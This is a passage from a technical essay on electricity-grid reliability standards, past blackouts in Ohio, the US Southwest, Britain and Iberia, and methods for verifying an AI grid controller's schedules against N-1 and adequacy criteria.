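There is no good evidence that anyone derived the one-day-in-ten-years standard from costs. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, a 2011 paper by the consultants Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, found only one justification in the literature it surveyed, which was that customers were used to roughly this level of reliability. Stephen and colleagues call the criterion arbitrary. Some utility may have done the calculation in an internal study, but neither paper cites one.

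### One phrase, several standards

WECC, the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, changes the meaning of "one day in ten years" in its *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022). The document treats the phrase as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. It then applies the threshold to each hour separately, so that every hour must have enough generation "99.8% of the time". That allows a 0.2 per cent chance of a shortage in an hour, but the document later allows only 0.02 per cent, which is ten times stricter. Since 2.4 hours is 0.027 per cent of a year, 99.8 is probably a misprint for 99.98.

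| Reading of "one day in ten years" | Fewest 100 MW units that pass |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1 days a year with a shortage | 12 |
| At most 2.4 hours a year of shortage | 11 |
| At most a 0.2% chance of shortage in any hour | 11 |
| At most a 0.02% chance of shortage in any hour | 12 |

The conversion to 2.4 hours goes wrong because a day with a shortage can contain anything from one to 24 hours of it. Therefore

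LOLE ≤ LOLH ≤ 24 × LOLE.

A grid with an LOLE of 0.1 days a year has an LOLH of at most 2.4 hours a year, but a grid with an LOLH of 2.4 hours could have shortages on as many as 24 separate days in ten years. Tindemans, Stephen and Figueroa Acevedo (2021), in slides for a NERC forum, compare this to a desert town that has had ten rainy days in a century. The town averages 0.1 rainy days a year, but that doesn't mean it gets 2.4 hours of rain a year, because the weather bureau counted only days.

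Another standard counts events, meaning unbroken runs of hours with a shortage. *Metrics Explainers*, from the US power industry's research institute EPRI, ranks one event in ten years as stricter than one day or 24 hours in ten years. That ranking holds when a day has separate shortages in the morning and evening, which count as two events. But a single shortage lasting three days is only one event, so the event standard is then the loosest of the three.

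Planners also differ on which hours to examine. The regional standard BAL-502-RF-03 covers only the peak hour of each day, according to the London Economics paper *Economic considerations for setting reliability standards for the wholesale power market* (Frayer, Chung and colleagues, 2023). But on a grid with a lot of solar power, the shortage may come after sunset, when demand has passed its peak. Some models count a loss of load as soon as operating reserves fall short, others only when operators disconnect customers. Even the British standard of three hours a year is slightly ambiguous, because the studies behind it use half-hour periods, and three hours of shortage could mean three of these periods or six.

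A formal specification can settle each of these points in a line, but the required reserve margin depends on which definition the engineer chooses. In Carden and colleagues' case study, a system with a peak of about 36,000 MW needed a margin of 14.5 per cent to limit shortfalls to 0.1 events a year, and 10 per cent to limit them to 2.4 hours a year. The difference is about 1,600 MW of generating capacity, or $160 million a year at the capacity cost they use.

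### What the last power station is worth

If an extra megawatt of capacity helps only during shortages, it pays for itself when the hours of shortage multiplied by the value of lost load (what customers lose per megawatt-hour not supplied) reach its yearly cost. The economically best target is therefore

LOLH = yearly cost of a megawatt ÷ value of lost load.

Carden and colleagues put the cost of a gas turbine at $100,000 per megawatt a year. If the value of lost load is $20,000 per MWh, the last turbine must prevent five hours of shortage a year to justify its cost. Dividing the turbine's cost by a target in hours a year gives the value of lost load that the target implies. A limit of 2.4 hours implies about $42,000 per MWh. In their case study, 0.1 events a year corresponded to about 0.3 hours, which implies about $330,000 per MWh.

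The result is similar for the small grid. The twelfth unit costs $10 million a year and prevents 215 MWh of lost load, at about $46,000 per MWh. A planner who valued lost load at $35,000 per MWh would stop at eleven units.

The benefit to each customer is also small. Carden and colleagues estimate that the average customer would lose about one minute of supply a year under the stricter reading and seven under the looser one, compared with about 150 minutes lost to faults on local distribution networks.

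They nevertheless reject the conclusion that the standard is too strict. When power is scarce, operators buy emergency supplies at very high prices long before they disconnect anyone, and an extra turbine replaces some of those purchases. During California's energy crisis of 2000–01, operators disconnected customers on six days, cutting about 8,000 MWh in total. At $10,000 per MWh, those outages cost about $80 million, while estimates of the crisis's total cost run to $50 billion.

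Once the case study counted such costs, the reserve margin with the lowest average cost rose from 9 to 12 per cent. Customers also dislike rare, very large bills. When the three consultants minimised the cost of a one-in-twenty bad year instead of an average one, the best margin was 15 per cent, slightly above what the 0.1-event rule required. Raising the margin from 12 to 15 per cent costs about $110 million a year in turbines, and it lowers the bill that customers have a 1 per cent chance of exceeding, from $1.3 billion to $359 million.

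Much of the cost of an emergency purchase, however, is a transfer from the buyer's customers to a neighbouring generator, so a regulator who counted both sides would want a lower margin. Carden and colleagues also admit that any risk adjustment is subjective. Their result shows that the old rule can give a margin close to a defensible one for one system, but they found no systematic relation between the two margins elsewhere. Under the same rule, a small system with weak links to its neighbours needed a margin of 23 per cent and faced little cost risk, while a large one with strong links and a lot of hydro, wind or similar capacity needed 18 per cent and faced much more cost risk.

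The required margin depends as much on the inputs as on the rule. Load patterns from five historical years, each scaled to the same peak and annual energy, gave required margins ranging from 8 to 14 per cent. Assuming no help from neighbouring grids adds between 4 and 8 percentage points. Two planners who agree on the definition of LOLE could therefore disagree about the margin by more than it would change if the standard switched from 0.1 days to 2.4 hours per year.

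The case for keeping the rule is mostly practical. Customers rarely complain about the reliability it gives them, and economic studies tend to recommend margins of 12 to 18 per cent for medium and large systems, about the same range as the rule produces. EPRI adds that the industry has little experience of setting targets in unserved energy, which some people find harder to explain than a day in ten years. Investors in power stations also need a target that stays the same for several years, and one based on the value of lost load would change with every new customer survey.

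### Texas after February 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies across Texas while demand for heating rose sharply. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. Utilities normally rotate such cuts between districts, but these were too large to rotate, so many homes had no power for days.

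Before the storm, the expected winter reserve margin was a healthy-looking 17.5 per cent, according to *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem*, by the Texas advocacy group Life:Powered. The calculation breaks down when many units fail for the same reason. Suppose that once a century a three-day freeze disables six of the small grid's twelve units and keeps demand at 800 MW around the clock. The freeze adds 3/100 = 0.03 days a year to the LOLE, bringing it to 0.097, still within the standard. But customers lose 200 MW for 72 hours, or 14,400 MWh. Averaged over the century, that is 144 MWh a year, five times the EUE from all ordinary breakdowns.

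The state legislature responded with Senate Bill 3, which required a reliability standard. The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted one on 29 August 2024. ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026) describes its three criteria:

- **Frequency:** on average, no more than 0.1 loss-of-load events a year across the simulated outcomes.
- **Duration:** the longest event in any simulated outcome must last less than 12 hours.
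- **Magnitude:** the largest event must not exceed the load that utilities can safely rotate.

The freeze barely affects the first criterion, because it counts as one event in a hundred years, but it clearly violates the second. The standard covers only generation shortages, so a storm that brings down lines would not count against it.

ERCOT's wording of the duration criterion is flawed as a specification. The longest event in a simulation tends to grow with the number of years simulated, because more years are more likely to include a worse storm. The same grid could pass with 1,000 simulated years and fail with 100,000. In the American Public Power Association's summary of the rule, an outage must be "expected to last less than 12 hours", which a programmer could read as a limit on the average, a much weaker test. A verifier needs a fixed percentile, such as a limit on the longest event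 in 99 per cent of simulated years.

Whether a grid meets the standard also depends on how likely the modellers think each storm is. If the freeze comes once in 50 years instead of once in 100, the small grid's LOLE rises to 0.127 and it fails the traditional test. ERCOT (2026) reports that some commenters opposed its proposal for weighting extreme weather in the model. They wanted either a rigorous probability analysis by meteorologists or new weights for the outliers alone. ERCOT also proposed modelling separate zones and the transmission limits between them, but for information only, so a zone short of power behind a congested line would not put the state out of compliance.

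The first assessment is due to cover 2026 and 2029, and its largest uncertainty is demand. A preliminary forecast put the 2029 peak at 278,003 MW, more than three times the 2023 record of about 85,500 MW, largely because of data centres that have asked for connections. ERCOT proposed two ways of adjusting the figure, one based on how many of the computing loads expected by March 2026 had started up. The governor then ordered an audit of the data centres, which ERCOT aims to finish by December, as Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. ERCOT warned in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that checking which projects are eligible would delay the load forecast and therefore the reliability assessment.

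Planners must also decide how much battery capacity to count. On Life:Powered's figures, the expected margin for January 2027 is about 10 per cent if 58 per cent of battery capacity is available at the peak, and 6.7 per cent if the share is 26 per cent, as ERCOT assumed a year earlier. A battery that lasts two hours can cover an evening peak but not a three-day freeze, so the share to count depends on which kind of shortage the planner has in mind.

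### Standards derived from costs, and standards for bad years

Under European law, a 2020 ACER decision prescribed a reliability standard in hours per year that depends on the value of lost load and the cost of new capacity, the two inputs to the formula above. Britain and Singapore both use three hours a year. If new capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt a year, that standard implies a value of lost load of about $33,000 per MWh.

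A survey of Texas customers produced almost the same value, $35,000 per MWh, which would justify an LOLH of about 2.9 hours. But the commission kept the traditional 0.1 events per year as its frequency criterion and uses the surveyed value to weigh the benefits of possible improvements.

The US Department of Energy's July 2025 report on grid reliability used thresholds of 2.4 hours of lost load a year and unserved energy of 0.002 per cent of demand. The first is one day in ten years converted to hours per year, and Stephen and colleagues warn against treating the converted figure as equivalent to the original standard. The second at least reflects the depth of a shortage, which a count of hours cannot.

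Because EUE is an average, two systems with the same EUE can still have very different worst years. Frayer and colleagues compare a system that fails to supply 1 per cent of its load in every simulated scenario with one that has the same EUE but fails to supply 50 per cent in one scenario out of 50. The conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, distinguishes them by averaging only the worst cases. Over the worst 2 per cent of scenarios, it is 1 per cent of load for the first system and 50 per cent for the second.

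Brazil adopted limits of this kind in 2019, after a drought. One requires unserved energy to stay within 5 per cent of the year's demand in the worst 1 per cent of simulated cases. Belgium has used a simpler version, which limits shortfalls to three hours in an average year and 20 hours in a 95th-percentile year.

European countries also rely on a continent-wide simulation, the European Resource Adequacy Assessment, to judge whether they will have enough capacity. An electricity market reform that took effect in July 2024 made this assessment more important. Under the reform, capacity mechanisms, which pay power stations to be available, no longer have to be temporary or a last resort. Critics had called the assessment method too complex, so the Commission asked for a simpler one. ACER published its final decision on the amended method on 17 March 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *ERAA* page.

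### What a controller could be held to

A verifier cannot check whether loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is below 0.1 days per year by observing the grid at a single moment. That observation shows only whether the grid has enough generation at the time, whereas LOLE is an average over many possible years, most of which will never happen.

Observing a grid in operation does not help much either. If shortage days are independent, a grid with an LOLE of exactly 0.1 has about a 90 per cent chance of a year without a shortage. The eleven-unit grid, which misses the standard by a factor of nearly six, still has a 57 per cent chance. Showing from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a grid meets the standard would take about 30 years without a shortage, and by then the power stations would have changed.

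Simulation can produce an estimate without the wait. In a chart from Tindemans and colleagues, the estimate settles at 0.1004, plus or minus 4.3 per cent, after several thousand samples. That margin covers only random sampling error, and the choice of weather or load pattern can shift the result far more.

A controller affects the LOLE because the planners' simulation assumes that somebody runs the fleet sensibly. Suppose the 5 per cent unavailability in the small grid covers breakdowns only. On a day when one of the twelve units is out for maintenance, the chance of a shortage rises from 0.018 to 0.155 per cent. The standard allows 0.033 more days of shortage a year, enough for 24 such maintenance days. If each unit needs 20 days, the fleet needs 240, and a controller that scheduled them all at full demand would raise the LOLE to 0.40 days a year. To meet the standard, it must do most of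 the work on days when demand is lower, or take out fewer units.

This suggests giving the controller a yearly risk budget. Let r_d be the probability of a shortage on day d, calculated the day before from the units in service and the forecast. A verifier can compute r_d for each proposed schedule and keep a running total, which must not exceed 0.1 for the year.

The trouble is that bad luck can use up the budget. Suppose four units have already broken down, and each of the eight still running has a 1 per cent chance of failing before the evening peak. The probability of a shortage is then 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7 per cent, three-quarters of the year's allowance in one day. After a second such day, no schedule would comply, just as N-1 rejects every schedule on a grid too damaged to meet it. A better rule would charge the controller only for risk that it could have avoided:

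Σ (r_d − r_d*) ≤ 0.033,

where r_d* is the lowest risk that any schedule could have achieved that day. Under this rule, the controller pays for badly timed maintenance and for batteries it emptied too early, but not for breakdowns. The planners remain responsible for building enough units.

When the grid is nearly short of supply, the adequacy rules also conflict with N-1. EPRI lists operators' options, which include importing from neighbours, lowering the voltage, using up reserves held against a sudden failure, and disconnecting customers in stages. With eight units running and 800 MW of demand, the small grid has no reserve. Disconnecting 100 MW for the four peak hours would restore N-1, but would leave 400 MWh of demand unserved with certainty. Running without a reserve leaves an expected 30 MWh or so unserved, but if a unit trips, the frequency falls at once and the whole system may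 be at risk. An operator makes that choice on the day, but a controller needs a written order of measures and a limit on how much reserve it may use before it disconnects anyone.

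## Testing the rules against past blackouts

Confirming a yearly expectation such as LOLE takes decades of operation. N-1 is easier to test because investigators publish flows, voltages and relay actions after a large blackout, often timed to the millisecond, and an engineer can check each part of the specification against them. Some blackouts are not fair tests, such as the Texas power cuts of 2021, because they came from a shortage of generation, which N-1 does not cover.

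### Five questions

For a past event, an engineer can turn the parts of the N-1 formula into questions:

1. Was the grid N-1 secure just before the first failure?
2. Did the operator know what state the grid was in?
3. Was the first failure on the contingency list C?
4. Were the limits L right, so that equipment within them was really safe?
5. Did protection systems and power stations behave as the model s assumed?

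If the grid was not N-1 secure, the operator was violating the rule, and the blackout is not evidence against the rule. If it was secure, a "no" to any of the last three questions shows which part of the specification or model needs repair. The operator's knowledge matters because a program that checks N-1 relies on the same measurements as the control room.

### 14 August 2003: Ohio to New York

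The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that just before 15:05 the grid there could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies.

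At 15:05:41 a 345 kV line sagged into a tree and tripped while carrying only 44 per cent of its emergency rating. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 at 88 per cent of its rating, and a third at 15:41 at 93 per cent. A program that compared flows with ratings would have found no overloads. The ratings assumed clearance that the lines no longer had because of the trees, and the Task Force named inadequate tree trimming as one of four groups of causes.

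The first trip left the grid unable to withstand another failure. NERC's rules, then voluntary, gave the operator 30 minutes to restore security, but the second line tripped 26 minutes later. FirstEnergy's control-room alarms had stopped working at 14:14, and for more than an hour nobody there realised. The operators took no effective action, and at 16:05:57 a relay on another 345 kV line responded to heavy flow at low voltage as if it were a short circuit and tripped the line. The cascade spread across the north-east within minutes. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that last trip would have prevented the cascade.

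### 8 September 2011: the US Southwest

*September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012) describes an 11-minute cascade that started when a 500 kV line faulted and tripped during maintenance work. *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (FERC and NERC, 2012) states that 2.7 million customers lost power in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. San Diego's utility alone lost about 4,300 MW.

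The line tripped at 15:27:39. Its power moved to lower-voltage networks and overloaded two transformers in California's Coachella Valley within 40 seconds. Their relays tripped at 127 per cent of the normal rating, not far above the emergency rating of 110 per cent, so operators had no time for the corrective actions that an emergency rating is supposed to allow.

The grid could not withstand the loss of one line, which is the standard N-1 contingency. Utility Dive reported that investigators blamed "operating in an unsecured state due to inadequate planning" and a lack of awareness of conditions that day. Operators had left parts of neighbouring networks and equipment below 100 kV out of their studies, so they overlooked the transformers. According to Layton, the regional reliability coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes. The coordinator's parent organisation, WECC, later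 agreed to a $16 million penalty, the last of six settlements (FERC, 2015).

### 9 August 2019: Great Britain

At 16:52 lightning struck the double-circuit line between Eaton Socon and Wymondley, north of London. Protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later, but by then the grid was losing generation. The table combines figures from the operator's technical report and TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*.

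| Generation lost | MW | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators that disconnected when the fault disturbed the voltage | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Little Barford gas power station, steam turbine | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators that disconnected because the frequency was falling fast | 350 | 1,481 |
| Little Barford, gas turbines | 397 | 1,878 |

National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve, the amount the security standard required to cover the largest single loss (National Grid ESO, 2020). The direct losses would have been 791 MW if Hornsea had stayed connected, or 887 MW if Little Barford had, both within the reserve. With both disconnected, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and automatic load shedding began. Over a million customers lost power for up to 45 minutes, according to Networks' *Blackout report highlights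 need for review of security of supply standards*, but the frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes.

Whether the grid failed an N-1 test or an N-3 test depends on how the losses are counted. The operator's interim report, quoted in AOL (2019), said that the two power stations failed "independently of one another", although each failure was "associated with the lightning strike". Counted separately, the losses of a line, a wind farm and a power station are three failures, which no grid plans for. But the lightning was a single event, and a correct model of it would have included everything that disconnected as a result. On that reading, the contingency was on the list, but the operator expected it to disconnect only small generators, and the model underestimated the loss by more than 900 MW.

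The second reading is more useful for writing a specification because it identifies something an engineer can fix. Hornsea's owner changed the plant's control software after it responded badly to the disturbance. The two plants' owners each paid £4.5 million after the investigation described in Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

### 28 April 2025: Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 disconnected all demand in mainland Spain (25,638 MW) and Portugal (5,900 MW), according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). A panel of 49 experts from transmission system operators, regulators and regional centres published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on that report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

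Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so whenever their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Large conventional plants had to adjust their absorption according to the voltage, but the panel found that several did so less than the rules required.

Between 12:03 and 12:22, operators dealt with two sets of oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. They cut exports and reconnected lines, which damped the swings but raised the voltage. The voltage rose quickly from 12:32.

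| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW; small ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
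| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses |

Regional coordination centres had found no N-1 violations in their planning studies. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish TSO's own account, gives the voltage at the 400 kV substation near Granada as below 418 kV before the trip and 424 kV after it. Spain's upper limit was 435 kV, so an N-1 check at that substation 27 seconds before the blackout would have passed with 11 kV to spare.

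A check of voltage on the 400 kV network would have passed, because the plants sat behind their own transformers, on local networks where the voltage could be too high while the 400 kV side was still normal. The upper voltage limit also left almost no room for error, since generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Elsewhere in Europe the upper limit is 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that some plants had protection set to trip below the level the rules required. Some plants also tripped without the required delay.

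A fraction of a kilovolt can decide who broke the rules. Red Eléctrica holds that the voltage was within limits when the first Badajoz plant tripped. Modern Power Systems reports a reading of 435.4 kV at that moment, but the panel warned that the loss of generation might already have affected the measurement. Red Eléctrica recommends that plants set their protection more than 2 per cent (about 9 kV) above the required level to allow for measurement errors.

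Load shedding then made the situation worse, because disconnecting customers also raises the voltage. The shedding worked as designed, but it is meant to restore frequency when generation is short. It corresponds to the fallback action in one version of the N-1 formula, and in this case the fallback was harmful. The panel's simulations show that more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid, but larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

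Operators had some warning and had ordered a gas plant in the south to start up for voltage control, but it needed an hour and a half. About 42 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was still disconnected at 12:32 because staff had to switch them by hand. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of the generators that Red Eléctrica blames, paid for EPRI's work, but the Spanish government's inquiry also found too little voltage control and failures in planning, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025).

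Even a detailed monitoring rule can miss an event this fast. ENTSO-E's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage stayed above 110 per cent of nominal for 16 seconds, so the final report records no overvoltage violation there, according to the excerpt in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). A controller using the scale's thresholds would have raised no voltage alarm before the blackout.

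### Broken, or kept without helping

| Question | 2003 | 2011 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 secure before the first failure? | Yes, but not after it | No | Yes, under the standard | Yes, in planning studies |
| Did the operator know the state? | No, alarms had failed | No | Yes, except how the plants would react | Partly; small solar plants were invisible |
| First failure on the list? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the Granada trip, no for the voltage rise before it |
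| Limits right? | No, because of trees | No, studies left out lower-voltage equipment | The reserve was too small for linked losses | No, 435 kV left no margin |
| Protection and plants as modelled? | No | No | No | No |
| Result | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule kept | Rule kept on paper |

The remedy for the 2003 and 2011 blackouts was to obey N-1. A program with accurate data could have raised the alarm in Ohio an hour before the cascade, and in the Southwest before anything failed. Both blackouts support automatic checking, provided that the program's data feed doesn't fail as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

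The difference between the 2011 and 2025 blackouts is less clear than the table suggests. In both, a single trip that any N-1 study would include started the chain of events that led to the blackout. If "N-1 secure" means that the real grid would survive, then Spain's grid was also insecure at 12:32. It counts as secure only because the prescribed studies, using the prescribed limits, found no violation. Spain's blackout is the worse case for a verifier, because the verifier would have certified the schedule.

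Red Eléctrica argues in its defence that the events went far beyond N-1, and counts them up to N-12. Its list includes two oscillations and conventional generators that absorbed too little reactive power, none of which is the loss of a component. Many of the other events were consequences of earlier ones. Counting each consequence as a new contingency would excuse any cascade, since every cascade involves the loss of many components.

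A longer contingency list would have helped in 2019. Covering both power stations and the small generators that tripped with the lightning would have required a reserve of about 1,530 MW instead of 1,000 MW. In 2025, a check of pairs of failures would probably have passed as well, because it would have used the same model, which assumed that plants stay connected at permitted voltages. Checking pairs might have forced Spain to schedule more voltage control, but only by luck. All four events had a "no" in the row on protection and plants, so better models of how equipment behaves under stress look like a more general remedy than a larger k.

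### How often components fail together

The usual case for N-1 depends partly on failures being independent, because only then are two failures at once too rare to plan for. In the earlier example of two lines in a storm, shared towers made the probability of a joint failure 40 times the product of the separate probabilities.

Outage records also indicate that failures close together in time are often not independent. AEMO counted 30 non-credible contingencies between May and October 2017. Suppose the eastern Australian grid had 1,000 unplanned trips in those six months, one every four and a half hours. If they were independent, about four pairs would fall within the same minute and 0.06 within the same second. The comparison is rough, because AEMO also counts the loss of a single busbar as non-credible, but coincidence cannot explain most of the 30.

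In Britain, NESO's current estimate of how often large simultaneous losses of generation occur is about 15 times its earlier one.

The Spanish case shows that multiplying probabilities can greatly underestimate risk when events are connected. If each of the 12 steps in Red Eléctrica's list had a one-in-ten chance on a given day and all were independent, they would coincide about once in 2.7 billion years. They happened together because high voltage and the same rules for reactive power connected them. A probabilistic criterion that assumed independence would have been no safer than N-1, and its low risk estimate might have made people more confident.

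### The failures nobody noticed

Blackouts are a biased sample because investigators do not write long reports about line trips that customers never noticed. A test set made only of blackouts can therefore show how N-1 fails but not how often it works. At the time of the 2019 power cut, lightning struck Britain's grid over 1,000 times a year without any loss of supply. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes Keith Bell's estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide, from all causes.

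N-1 also protects against some failures that are not on the list. Operators had taken no special precautions before 27 of the 30 Australian events, and none of those 27 blacked out a whole state, as the 2016 storm did in South Australia. Keeping the three-line network at 800 MW instead of 1,200 leaves spare capacity that can also help it withstand other failures. In Ohio in 2003, the grid started out secure, and operators had an hour to prevent the cascade even though three major lines failed.

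The 27 events are not strong evidence, however. Even if each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a state-wide blackout, all 27 would pass without one about 6 per cent of the time. The records also don't separate the effect of N-1 from that of load shedding, cautious ratings or mild weather. To measure how much of the protection comes from the rule, an engineer would have to replay the uneventful trips in a simulator, with and without the N-1 limits, and count the blackouts in each case.

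## Checking an AI controller against the finished specification

Suppose engineers have specified every term in the N-1 formula. The contingency list C updates with the weather, every limit in L has a number, the permitted actions A have response times, and D states how much supply may be lost after a failure. An AI controller proposes schedules for the grid. Engineers can check each schedule just before it takes effect, without knowing how the controller works. They can also analyse the controller in advance and try to prove properties of every schedule it could produce.

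### Checking each schedule

For each proposed schedule, a program removes one listed component, solves the AC power-flow equations, compares every flow and voltage with its limit, and repeats this for the rest of the list. A single violation is enough to reject the schedule.

In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) timed this check on a 300-bus test network with about 268 single-line outages. Each outage took about 12 milliseconds, so the whole list took about three seconds. That is fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes, because the program needs to check only the schedule that the controller finally chooses. Manoharan considers a full check too slow to repeat after every candidate action, and 1,000 candidates would take 50 minutes.

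The controller also needs a fallback for when the verifier rejects an action. In an arrangement Dalrymple described in ARIA's 2024 programme thesis, the verifier must show before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the verifier has already shown at the previous step that the backup can make the system safe.

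In the three-line network, suppose the controller schedules 960 MW while a storm approaches. The schedule may pass against the current list, but if the loss of two lines together could be added to the list within the hour, the limit would drop to 400 MW. The verifier should accept 960 MW only if the backup can replace 560 MW with the city's own generation in time.

A power-flow solution describes the grid only after it has settled. In *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) studied the seconds before that on a 118-bus network. They simulated a short circuit on one phase of a line, which lasted a tenth of a second on average before the line returned to normal. The resulting power swings can overload a line or transformer elsewhere, even though no component is lost. In the reported comparisons, adding random disturbances near the fault increased the number of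 lines affected. Almada and colleagues do not claim that the random version is more accurate, and their model holds voltages fixed. The model can show engineers which faults to simulate in detail, but it cannot certify a schedule.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. A common type of unit passes a number on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose a very small network sets the flow F on the three lines from the city's demand d, which can be anywhere between 900 and 1,100 MW:

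F = 700 + max(0, d − 900) − 0.9 × max(0, d − 950).

The verifier has to prove that F never exceeds 800 MW:

1. It bounds each unit separately. The first adds at most 200 and the second subtracts at least 0, so F is at most 900. This bound is too loose, because the two extremes cannot occur at the same demand.
2. It splits the range at 950, where the second unit switches on.
3. Below 950, F is at most 750. Above 950, F rises by 0.1 MW for each extra megawatt of demand and reaches 765.
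4. Both parts stay below 800, so the property holds for every demand in the range, including those that nobody tested.

Larger networks may need many splits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains to control engineers how alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, works. The tool calculates guaranteed bounds over a region, discards the parts that already pass, and splits the others. It placed first of 13 tools in the competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

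The competition's specifications have had some of the same problems as grid standards. The original file format had no well-defined syntax, so each tool read the files slightly differently until a version with a formal grammar came out in 2026. Earlier rules also allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with a counterexample that counted only because of the tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample can't overturn a proof. This problem would often arise with grid controllers, because the cheapest schedules tend to lie right at a limit.

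*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies verification to neural networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses. The networks take the demand at each bus and predict the cheapest generation schedule, which a solver normally computes. One design predicts the generators' settings and leaves a conventional solver to work out the rest of the grid. Standard verification methods struggle with that solver because it repeats its calculation until the answer settles. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, so a verifier can bound the current on a line from the voltages at its two ends.

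Giraud and colleagues also included the worst possible violation in the training, so the network learned to reduce it. They report the first complete verification of every operating constraint for networks this large. Verification here means proving an upper bound on the worst violation, which may be above zero.

The second design may also predict voltages that imply a slightly different demand from the real one. Giraud and colleagues accept a total mismatch of up to 1 per cent, which would have been 256 MW on the Spanish grid just before the 2025 blackout. Their constraints apply only to the intact grid, so covering N-1 would mean repeating the proof with each listed component removed.

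### Keeping a moving system within bounds

A proof about frequency or voltage has to cover the whole path after a disturbance. A control barrier function does this by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −k × h.

For a lower frequency limit of 49.5 Hz, let h be the frequency minus 49.5, and let k be 0.5 per second. On a grid with 120 GVA·s of inertia, the rule gives these limits:

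| Frequency | Fastest permitted fall | Largest permitted shortage of generation |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9 Hz | 0.2 Hz per second | 960 MW |
| 49.7 Hz | 0.1 Hz per second | 480 MW |
| 49.6 Hz | 0.05 Hz per second | 240 MW |
| 49.5 Hz | None | None |

A safety filter between the controller and the grid changes the controller's commands only as much as needed to satisfy the rule. If the grid is short by 1,800 MW at 49.9 Hz, the filter must add at least another 840 MW, for example from batteries. If only 500 MW is available, no command satisfies the rule and the guarantee fails.

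Real equipment also responds with a delay, because a command passes through several other control systems before it affects the frequency. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) extends the method to such chains of controllers. It also covers voltage, which earlier barrier methods for power systems left out by simplifying the network equations.

Albustami and colleagues combine the filter with an offline proof method called reachability analysis. The analysis calculates a region guaranteed to contain every path the system could take under any disturbance within stated bounds, then checks that the whole region is safe. They report certified safety under forecast errors for a standard two-area test system and a 39-bus network. Earlier reachability proofs covered power systems of up to about 30 buses, without a safety filter.

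The proof applies only while the equations stay smooth, so it excludes the hard limiters, deadbands and discrete switching found in real equipment. The trips in the last 27 seconds of the Spanish blackout were all discrete switching events.

### Why past performance is a poor guide

When a full check takes too long, engineers can check a subset of the outages. Operators already score each outage's danger with a quick linear estimate and skip those that look harmless. An engineer could use past operating data to find a score below which few outages caused overloads, then skip every outage that scores lower.

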